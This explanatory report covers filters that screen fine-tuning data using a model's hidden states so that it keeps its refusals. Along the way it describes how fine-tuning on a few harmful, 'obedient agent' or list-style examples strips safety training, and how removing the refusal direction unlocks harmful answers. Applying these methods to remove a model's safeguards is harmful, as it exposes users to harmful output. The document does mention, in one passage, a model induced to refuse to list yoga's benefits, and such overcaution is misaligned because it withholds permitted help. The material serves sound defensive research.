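# Filtering fine-tuning data by a language model's internal activations to protect its safety training

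## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and what a data filter can do

Activation filtering screens data before it is used to fine-tune a language model. A program runs each candidate example through the model, reads the model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing the example, also called hidden states), and drops the examples that score as risky. The aim is for the model to learn its new task and still refuse harmful requests. Interest in these filters grew out of 2023 experiments in which further training undid part of a model's safety training even when the new data contained nothing objectionable.

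### What fine-tuning does to an aligned model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it on a large body of text, then on examples and human feedback that teach it to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The resulting model is called aligned, and it refuses requests such as help with committing fraud.

Many users then want something more specialised, such as a model that answers in the style of their own customer-service desk. They get it by supervised fine-tuning, a short further round of training on requests paired with the responses they want. With an open model they can do this on their own machines. With a closed one they upload a file of examples and the provider does the training. Each example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target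 response *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the target responses as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

The sum runs over the *m* examples, and each term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the response in the data. The sum has no term for refusals, so the model keeps what it learned about them in safety training only to the extent that the new weights happen to preserve it.

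Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much of a model's safety training survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and then gave each one 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. Later papers call this test set HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers that got a 5, before and after fine-tuning.

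| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (worst case over training lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because the system prompts do.)

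Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the attack on Llama-2 took five weight updates. The test included none of the training examples, so both models had learned something more general than the ten harmful answers.

The "obedient agent" examples contain no harmful text. Qi and colleagues wrote ten short conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent and either restates that identity or gives a fixed, eager opening phrase and then carries out a harmless instruction. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

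The Alpaca and Dolly rows are the ones that concern an ordinary user. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 demonstrations of instruction-following, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used to train a small model of the same name. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the demonstrations, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project. Dolly contains 15,000 prompts and responses written by close to 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). One pass of fine-tuning on either dataset raised the share of harmful answers by between 11.5 and 26.3 percentage points, although nobody assembled either one to make a model unsafe.

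Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for this loss of safety but did not decide between them. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness. They also found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The loss of safety therefore depends on both the data and the training settings, and a data filter can change only the data.

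Fine-tuning on school arithmetic can weaken a model's refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They tested it on DirectHarm4, their own deliberately hard set of 400 blunt harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, rose from 2.75% to 11%. With Llama's recommended safety prompt present in both training and testing, it rose from 0% to 18%. But when they trained with an ordinary chat prompt and added the safety prompt only at test time, the ASR stayed near 1%. Evidently, a user can recover at least some of the lost refusal behaviour without changing the training data.

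Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 examples drawn from Alpaca or Dolly. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4 rose from 11% to 61.75% with Alpaca and to 80.5% with Dolly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative, it rose from 12.75% to only 23.75% with Alpaca, but to 79% with Dolly. None of these experiments includes a leading model of 2026, and it is unclear how far the figures apply to much larger systems.

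### Explicitly harmful and safety-degrading examples

A fine-tuning example is explicitly harmful if its text shows a harmful request being answered. For instance, a user might ask for a text message that would trick pensioners into giving away their bank details, and the response might be a message ready to send.

Suppose the same file also contains a request for ways to make a small kitchen feel larger, answered with a numbered list about mirrors, pale paint and open shelves. The pair looks harmless, but if training on it makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests, it is a safety-degrading example, a term introduced in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Only an experiment could show whether this pair has that effect. The example uses a numbered list because *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that the harmless-looking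 examples that did the most damage were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Li and colleagues' filter scored as riskiest for Llama-3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with a dataset average of 276.

The obedient-agent conversations also count as safety-degrading, although someone wrote them to do damage. The category covers both accidental harm and disguised attacks.

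A filter may target either kind of example, but each requires different evidence. People can label explicitly harmful examples, and several datasets supply such labels. One that recurs in this literature, from *BeaverTails* (2023), consists of question-answer pairs, each labeled harmful or benign. No annotator can label a safety-degrading example by reading it, because the term describes an effect of training, and the effect may depend on the model and on the rest of the data. The count of point-by-point answers just mentioned was 516 for Llama-3 and 558 for Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, so the riskiest thousand examples clearly differed between models. There is still some overlap, as He and colleagues found that examples they chose using Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B.

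A model can still give many harmful answers after every example labelled harmful is removed from its fine-tuning data. Choi, Du and Li (2024) tested this in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on 3,000 BeaverTails pairs, 30% of them harmful, a moderation model judged 40.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to test questions harmful. When they used only the benign pairs, the figure fell to 32.0%. Even perfect detection of explicitly harmful examples could therefore remove less than a quarter of the harmful answers in that setting. The comparison does not show how much of the remaining 32% the benign pairs caused and how much the model would have produced anyway.

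### Hidden states, similarity and directions

The model's internal response to an example might reveal that the example is harmful to train on, even when its words do not. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (around thirty in the open models that these papers use). In every layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward module then adds the result of a further calculation on that vector alone. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that leaves that layer. An example of 200 tokens in a model of 32 layers therefore has 6,400 hidden states, and the filter's designer has to choose which to read.

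The position of the token matters because a hidden state can reflect only that token and the text before it. The hidden state at the last token of the request can reflect the request but not the response, while the one at the last token of the response can reflect the whole example. Some filters average the hidden states over the response instead of using a single token.

Comparing two hidden states takes no more than school geometry. The dot product of **a** and **b** multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors:

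$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The vectors **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. The cosine similarity between **a** and (−4, 3) is 0 because they are at right angles. Doubling **a** changes neither result because cosine similarity ignores length.

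The projection of **a** onto a direction is the dot product of **a** with a vector of length 1 in that direction. It measures how far **a** extends along the direction, so it depends on the length of **a**. For example, the projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0) is 3, and that of (6, 8), which is twice as long, is 6.

A direction is usually computed by subtracting the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of another. Suppose the hidden states for a set of harmful answers average (5, 2) and those for refusals of the same requests average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives (1, 0), the direction from refusing to complying. A candidate's projection onto this direction measures how far it lies towards complying. The formulas are the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of coordinates. Filters use several such directions, including the refusal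 direction, which contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones.

All of them rely on a difference between two averages, which captures everything on which the two groups differ. Refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, so a direction built from them may partly measure length. The long lists near the top of the rankings might really weaken refusals, or they might score highly because of their form. The only way to find out is to train a model on them.

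### From a vector to a filter

These filters follow the same steps whichever score they use. The operator first runs each example, request and response together, through the aligned model without changing its weights, and takes one vector from that pass, either a single hidden state or an average of several. The operator then computes a score from the vector, such as its cosine similarity to known harmful examples, its projection onto a direction, or its distance from the bulk of the data. Once every example has a score, the operator ranks them, drops those above a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

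Much of the appeal of filtering by activations is that it takes little computation. Reading hidden states requires running the model but no training and no gradients (the derivatives that training uses to update weights). Li and colleagues scored the Alpaca dataset with Llama-3.1 in half an hour on one graphics processor. A method that compares gradients took three hours on four processors, and one that first trains a separate ranking model took six hours on eight.

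Choosing the threshold is the least principled step in filtering. Choi and colleagues set theirs using 100 labelled examples. Li and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, remove the highest-scoring fifth of a 10,000-example dataset, whatever the scores are. Removing a fixed fifth discards 2,000 examples even if none are risky, and leaves some risky examples in the dataset if they make up more than a fifth of it.

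### Three ways to judge a filter

The simplest way to test a filter is to compare its flags with human labels. The researcher takes a dataset such as BeaverTails and counts how many of the examples labelled harmful the filter flags, and how many of those labelled benign it also flags. This requires no fine-tuning, and it suits a filter for explicitly harmful examples. It is misleading for safety-degrading examples, because they are labelled benign and the test counts each correct flag as an error.

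He et al. introduced a different check, the selection test, which involves fine-tuning the model only on the highest-scoring examples and seeing whether it becomes less safe. They first used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. Then they picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose final hidden states had the highest cosine similarity to those of a few harmful examples, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, and tested it on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an older test set. The ASR was 71.0%, compared with 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples and 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. The effect was weaker on Dolly, where the ASR was 31.8% for the selected examples and 8.2% for random ones.

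This test gives direct evidence that a score predicts damage, which no label can provide, but the evidence applies to groups of examples and is not certain for any single one. Testing both ends of the ranking is also useful. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca by the similarity of gradients to harmful examples alone, the 100 lowest-scoring examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top 100. The ranking had therefore failed, which testing only the top 100 would not have shown.

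A selection test also trains only on examples from the extreme of the ranking, whereas a real dataset mixes such examples with thousands of others. A removal test is closer to actual use. In this test, researchers drop the highest-scoring examples, fine-tune on the rest and measure safety. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on their own filter, DataShield, which this report calls the compliance-shift filter because an unrelated July 2026 paper uses the same name. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Dolly, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised the ASR on DirectHarm4 to 91%, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples and 2% for the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. But dropping the top 2,000 of 10,000 examples and training on the other 8,000 only reduced the ASR to 60%, from 79% with no filter. The original model's ASR was 12.75%. The damage therefore seems to come from much of the dataset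 rather than a small group of bad examples, although high-scoring examples contribute more each.

A removal test should also measure the effect of dropping the same number of examples at random, because training on less data may by itself do less harm. In the BeaverTails experiment with 30% harmful pairs, Choi and colleagues' filter lowered the share of harmful answers from 40.9% to 29.6%, but random removal of the same number of pairs lowered it to 37.5%. Close to a third of the filter's apparent benefit therefore did not depend on which pairs it removed. Zhang and colleagues' removal test compares their filter with four others but not with random removal, so the 19 points above may overstate their filter's benefit.

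ASR figures are also hard to compare between papers. Partly for this reason, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a standard test with 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, 400 of them text-only. They define ASR as the share of answers that a classifier judges to show the harmful behaviour, so the figure depends on the classifier as well as the model. With the keyword-matching classifiers used in earlier work, they found that changing only the permitted length of the answer could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Papers on filters have used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to judge answers.

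Papers that use the same judge can still report different results. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use Llama Guard 3 and report HarmBench results for the same two models before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report 9.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhang and colleagues report 3.5% for the first and 9.5% for the second. One of the papers may have swapped its labels. So a difference of a few points between filters means little unless both figures come from the same experiment.

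## Nearness to harmful and safe reference examples

The simplest activation score measures how close a candidate's activations are to those of examples already known to be damaging. He and colleagues used such a score in their selection test and call the method representation matching. They randomly drew ten examples about illegal activities from the 100 harmful requests and answers that Qi and colleagues had used to break safety training. They ran each request and its response together through Llama-2-7B-Chat and kept the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the response. They did the same for every candidate in Alpaca and in Dolly, then ranked the candidates by cosine similarity to the harmful examples.

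They reasoned that if the model processes two examples similarly, training on either should change its weights similarly. A harmless example close to a harmful one would then do some of the same damage. The examples they picked from Alpaca look harmless. One asks for five ways to motivate yourself, another asks for four tips on saving money, and all the top picks have lists for answers. Yet five passes of training on these 100 examples produced the ASR of 71.0% mentioned earlier, against 13.0% for random ones. The standard deviation was 2.0 points across repeat runs on the chosen examples and 8.6 points across the random draws. One pass over the whole of Alpaca, in larger batches, gave 34.6%. On Dolly, the whole dataset did more damage than the chosen examples, with 44.8% against 31.8%.

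The chosen Alpaca examples had a smaller lead over random ones on the three models that were not used to choose them. The ASR of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 71.8% with the chosen examples and 28.8% with random ones. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 57.0% and 25.9%, and for Gemma-7B 49.3% and 34.2%. The effect is much smaller in some later experiments. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.59 on AdvBench after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples and 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data. For Qwen3-4B the scores were 1.04 and 1.00.

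### Comparing gradients instead

A hidden state describes how the model processes an example, which is only indirect evidence of what training on it would do. He and colleagues' second method, gradient matching, estimates the effect of training directly. Write ∇ℓ(z; θ) for the gradient of the loss ℓ on example *z*, where the loss is the quantity that training reduces. One training step on *z* with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ). To a first approximation, the loss on some other example *z′* then falls by

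$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

If *z′* is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large dot product means that a training step on *z* also makes the harmful answer more probable, whatever *z* is about.

He et al. made three changes before using gradient similarity as a score. They computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response, where a refusal usually appears. They scaled the gradients to a common length, because unscaled gradients favoured short examples. They also added a second reference set that paired the same ten harmful requests with safe answers. Each candidate's score was its similarity to the average harmful gradient minus its similarity to the average safe gradient. Without this subtraction, the ranking failed on both Dolly and Alpaca.

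The 100 examples that gradient matching picked from Alpaca raised the ASR to 66.5%, slightly less than representation matching did. On Dolly, gradient matching did better, with an ASR of 53.3% against 31.8% for representation matching, although the standard deviation of 17.4 points makes the size of that advantage uncertain. Gradient matching can be sensitive to the choice of references. In one set of runs, cutting the harmful references from ten to five lowered the ASR for the 100 highest-scored examples from 54.8% to 17.1%.

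### Scoring against both harmful answers and refusals

Li and colleagues used the same pair of reference sets with hidden states. Their filter, LARF (Layer-Aware Representation Filtering), starts from 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories in an existing safety dataset. Each request appears twice, once with a harmful answer from a model without safety training and once with a refusal. The operator runs all 200 examples through the aligned model and reads the hidden state at the end token, which closes the response. Li and colleagues test which layer most affects refusals, and LARF reads only that layer.

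The operator then averages the 100 vectors for harmful answers into one mean, **r**<sub>unsafe</sub>, and the 100 vectors for refusals into another, **r**<sub>safe</sub>. A candidate's vector **r**<sub>i</sub>, from the same layer and the same token position, gets a two-sided score:

$$\text{score}_i=\cos(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_{\text{safe}})$$

A positive score means that the candidate lies closer in angle to the harmful answers than to the refusals.

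A small example shows why subtracting similarity to the safe mean matters. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the safe mean is (3, 4), each of length 5. The candidate (5, 0) has a dot product of 20 with the harmful mean and 15 with the safe mean. Dividing by the lengths gives cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so its two-sided score is 0.2. The candidate (1, 1) has a dot product of 7 with both means and a length of about 1.41, so both similarities are about 0.99 and its two-sided score is 0. A one-sided score, which uses only similarity to the harmful mean, rates (1, 1) as much riskier than (5, 0), but the two-sided score reverses that order.

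The subtraction cancels what the two reference groups have in common. The harmful mean is (3.5, 3.5) plus (0.5, −0.5), and the safe mean is (3.5, 3.5) minus (0.5, −0.5). The candidate (1, 1) points along the shared part, (3.5, 3.5), so it is equally similar to both groups. In LARF the two groups contain the same requests, so the shared part should include their subject matter. A pharmacist's question about safe doses might lie near the harmful references just because many of them concern drugs, but it would lie near the refusals to those requests for the same reason.

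Written another way, with hats for vectors scaled to length 1, the score is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{unsafe}}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{safe}})$$

It is therefore a projection of the rescaled candidate onto a single direction, which runs from refusing towards answering harmfully.

The shared part still affects the score through the length of the candidate's vector. For example, adding (5, 5) along the shared direction to the candidate (5, 0) gives (10, 5). Its similarities are 0.98 and 0.89, so the score drops to 0.09, even though the two coordinates still differ by 5. Like any difference between averages, the score can also rise with text length or other features unrelated to harm.

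### LARF's selection test

Li and colleagues scored every example in Alpaca and Dolly separately for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-scored examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scored. They trained for three passes using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the fine-tuned models' answers to three sets of harmful requests. For comparison, they also trained on 1,000 random examples, averaging the results over three draws, and on the examples that three other methods ranked highest and lowest.

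Two of these three methods, Bi-Anchoring and GradSafe, use gradients. Bi-Anchoring is the gradient matching of He et al. under another name, here with LARF's reference examples. GradSafe uses the gradients of only the weights that matter most for safety. It replaces each response with the word "Sure", so it ignores the real response's content. The third method, SEAL, trains a separate model to rank the data.

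The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4. When a cell has two figures, the first is for the highest-scored 1,000 examples and the second for the lowest-scored.

| Model and dataset | Before | Random | LARF | Bi-Anchoring | GradSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 11.25% | 25.00% | 52.00% / 0.75% | 49.00% / 4.25% | 28.00% / 39.00% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 11.25% | 55.25% | 79.25% / 7.50% | 74.50% / 37.50% | 75.00% / 70.00% |
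| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 13.25% | 22.50% | 49.50% / 0.25% | 11.00% / 2.50% | 7.50% / 41.00% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 13.25% | 54.00% | 84.00% / 3.75% | 67.25% / 37.25% | 59.50% / 52.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.25% | 27.50% | 44.50% / 0.25% | 44.50% / 7.75% | 26.00% / 36.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.25% | 50.50% | 83.75% / 9.50% | 60.50% / 20.25% | 66.50% / 44.00% |

LARF's highest-scored examples did more damage than random ones in all six settings, by 17 to 33 points. Its lowest-scored examples left the model safer than before fine-tuning in five settings and almost unchanged in the sixth. The competing methods sorted the data less well. GradSafe's ranking of Alpaca was backwards for all three models, and Bi-Anchoring's lowest-scored Dolly examples still raised the ASR to between 20% and 38%.

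Li and colleagues say that LARF achieves the highest ASR for every model on both datasets, but their figures include exceptions. For Llama-3 and Dolly, GradSafe's highest-scored examples led to a higher ASR than LARF's on HarmBench (82.0% against 78.5%) and HEx-PHI (74.1% against 69.0%). Bi-Anchoring also ties with LARF on Qwen2.5 and Alpaca in the table above.

The table omits SEAL because the figures reported for it look wrong. Li and colleagues report the same 18 values for SEAL's highest-scored examples as for its lowest-scored ones, which is very unlikely if they came from separate training runs. Zhang and colleagues' table has 16 of the same 18 values for the highest-scored examples, so they probably copied them. Neither paper provides a sound comparison with SEAL.

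Zhang and colleagues seem to have rerun LARF on the same models and datasets, and they found a similar pattern. LARF's highest-scored examples again did more damage than random ones on DirectHarm4 in all six settings, and its lowest-scored examples never raised the ASR above 19.25%. The researchers were promoting a competing filter, so they had little reason to favor LARF. The size of LARF's lead over random selection is less certain. For Llama-3.1 and Dolly, its highest-scored examples gave an ASR of 84.00% in one paper and 82.75% in the other, but random examples gave 54.00% in the first and 21.50% in the second. The lead was therefore 30 points in one paper and about 61 in the other, perhaps because the training settings differed.

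The damage also varied by subject. Li and colleagues found that training on the highest-scored Alpaca examples markedly raised the attack success rate for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but did not significantly change it for physical harm or illegal activities. LARF's references include all of these subjects, so closeness to the harmful mean does not predict which kinds of refusal will weaken.

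### Whether nearness predicts the effect of training

There is some mathematical reason to expect similar hidden states to lead to similar training updates, but it is only half of what the argument needs. Consider the last weight matrix in the model, which turns the final hidden state **h** into a score for each possible next token. Let **p** be the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens, and let **y** be 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for all others. The gradient for this matrix at one token position is (**p** − **y**)**h**ᵀ, and the dot product of two such gradients is

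$$\big[(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y})\cdot(\mathbf{p}'-\mathbf{y}')\big]\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}')$$

The first factor measures how similar the model's errors are, and the second measures how similar the hidden states are. Comparing hidden states gives only the second. Two examples with nearly identical hidden states can push this matrix in unrelated or even opposite directions if the data corrects the model differently in each. This calculation is simplified to one matrix and one token, but it explains how a nearness score could work on one dataset and fail on another.

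He and colleagues found such a failure on GSM8K, a dataset of maths word problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems gave an ASR of 41.0%. The 100 problems that representation matching scored highest gave only 18.3%, and the 100 it scored lowest gave 47.3%, so a filter that removed the highest-scored problems would have kept the more harmful ones. Gradient matching ordered the same dataset correctly, with 53.4% for its highest-scored problems and 19.4% for its lowest. Their explanation is that representation information "does not correlate with model updates". That seems too strong given their own results on Alpaca, but it is a fair warning about using the score on a new kind of data.

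Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, gave LARF's two-sided score a harder test than comparing the extremes. They fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of LARF's ranking to the bottom. If the score measures risk along its whole range, the ASR should fall from each group to the next. They used a different set of harmful questions, CategoricalHarmfulQA, and two models that Li and colleagues' main test did not include.

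| Model and dataset | Highest-scored | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group | Lowest-scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 13.8% | 22.4% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 61.3% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 43.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 64.7% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 1.3% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
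| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

The ASR does not fall steadily in any of the six rows. Some of the reversals are small enough to be noise between training runs, and for Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 the upper part of the ranking is still clearly more dangerous than the bottom. For Llama-2 the score failed altogether. A reward model that scored the same Dolly data for safety selected 1,000 examples that raised Llama-2's ASR to 44.4%, so the failure is due to how LARF ranked the damaging examples, not to the model's general resistance.

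He and colleagues' representation score did worse in the same experiment. On Qwen3 and Dolly, its highest-scored group gave an ASR of 9.6% and its lowest-scored group 25.6%. The version tested may differ from the original, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as using safe references as well as harmful ones. They also have an interest in the comparison because they propose a competing method, which scores the weight update that each example would cause. In their tests of that method, ASR fell steadily in 10 of 12 settings, which would fit the view that the update matters more than the hidden state.

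The runs of a selection test differ only in their training data, so something about the high-scored examples must cause the extra damage. The test does not show that nearness to harmful examples is the cause, because the high-scored examples differ from the rest in other ways.

One of those differences, the list format, does damage by itself. He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The requests stayed the same and the content changed little, but the ASR after training on them rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. That is about three quarters of the increase that representation matching achieved by choosing different examples. The score evidently reflects something besides the format, because training on 100 random Alpaca examples that ask for lists gave an ASR of 39.4%, while training on the 100 lists that representation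 matching chose gave 71.0%.

Response length is harder to rule out. For Llama-3, responses in LARF's highest-scored thousand Alpaca examples average 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the lowest-scored thousand. On Dolly, the averages are 320, 75 and 14. Li and colleagues suggest that length is part of the mechanism, because an aligned model usually answers a harmful request with a short refusal, and training on long, point-by-point answers may disrupt that pattern. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the examples that damage safety are outliers in the dataset.

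Refusals may be part of why training on the lowest-scored examples makes a model safer. Li and colleagues do not mention removing refusals from their data before scoring it, as He and colleagues did. Any refusals left in Alpaca or Dolly would lie close to LARF's safe mean and end up among the lowest-scored examples, and training on them would teach the model to refuse. That could help explain how training on 1,000 of those examples took Llama-3 from 11.25% to 0.75%.

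To separate nearness from these other features, researchers would need to compare high-scored and low-scored examples that have the same length and format and contain no refusals. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues make this comparison in their selection tests.

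## Harmful requests and the refusal direction

LARF scores a request and its response together. A filter can also score the request alone, using the hidden state just before the response begins, and the best-known way to do this relies on the refusal direction. To find it, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and subtracted one mean hidden state from the other:

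$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{h}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here **h**(x) is the hidden state for instruction *x* at one layer and one token position. They tried the positions of the few tokens that a chat template adds after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the model's. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate for **r**. They kept the candidate that was best at suppressing refusals when removed and causing them when added, while changing little else.

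Removing a direction means subtracting each hidden state's projection onto it. With **r̂** for **r** scaled to length 1,

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

If **r̂** is (1, 0), removing the component along it changes the hidden state (5, 2) to (0, 2). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models then answered harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding **r** at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

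They also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. On 159 HarmBench requests, this raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 22.6% with the default system prompt and reached 79.9% without one. The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points.

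These experiments show that refusals depend on the direction, but a filter needs harmful requests to have a higher cosine similarity to **r** than harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found this difference in the smallest Qwen model. When they appended a string of characters optimised to prevent refusals, however, the similarity for harmful requests fell to about the level of harmless ones.

### The Refusal-Teacher filter

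Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, built a filter based on the refusal direction for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They train a separate model, the Refusal-Teacher, to place harmful and harmless prompts far apart along this direction, rather than taking the direction from an existing aligned model.

The teacher learns from 5,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless Alpaca prompts paired with helpful answers. Besides the usual loss on those responses, its training includes a separation loss:

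$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big|1+\cos(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{harmless}}),\mathbf{r})\big|+\big|1-\cos(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{harmful}}),\mathbf{r})\big|\Big)$$

This sum is zero when every harmless prompt has a cosine of −1 with **r** and every harmful prompt has a cosine of 1. A harmful prompt with a cosine of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the sum. The hidden states change as the teacher trains, so the procedure recomputes **r** at regular intervals.

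After training, the teacher's weights stay fixed. The operator runs each customer prompt through the teacher, takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and drops the example if the cosine similarity between that state and **r** exceeds a threshold τ. The score does not depend on the response in the customer's example.

Ham and colleagues tested the filter on files of 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from one of four harmless datasets.

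| Source of the harmless prompts | Harmful prompts removed | Harmless prompts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 100.00% | 97.70% |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 99.91% | 95.30% |
| AG News (news items) | 99.91% | 99.86% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 99.90% | 77.04% |

The results on harmful prompts are nearly perfect, but those prompts came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, as the teacher's harmful training prompts (with no overlap). BeaverTails questions are also easy to separate from film reviews. The AlpacaEval row is closer to what a general-purpose assistant would train on, and there the filter discards 23% of the harmless prompts. In a file with 900 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, it would discard about 207 harmless prompts, or two thirds of everything it removes.

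The filter was less accurate on harmful prompts from other sources. Ham and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and is 100% for a perfect filter. With τ = 0 and harmless prompts from the test set JailbreakBench, the teacher's F1 was 93.4% for harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 79.8% for those from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 3 scored 88.7% on the JailbreakBench prompts without any extra training. The teacher did better on disguised requests, scoring 92.9% on prompts with optimised suffixes and 82.1% on prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak generator. An ordinary linear classifier, trained on Llama-3-8B's hidden states for BeaverTails and Alpaca, scored only 52.4% and 48.4% on these. Training the teacher to separate the prompts may therefore matter more than simply using hidden states.

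### What the filter adds to safety and accuracy

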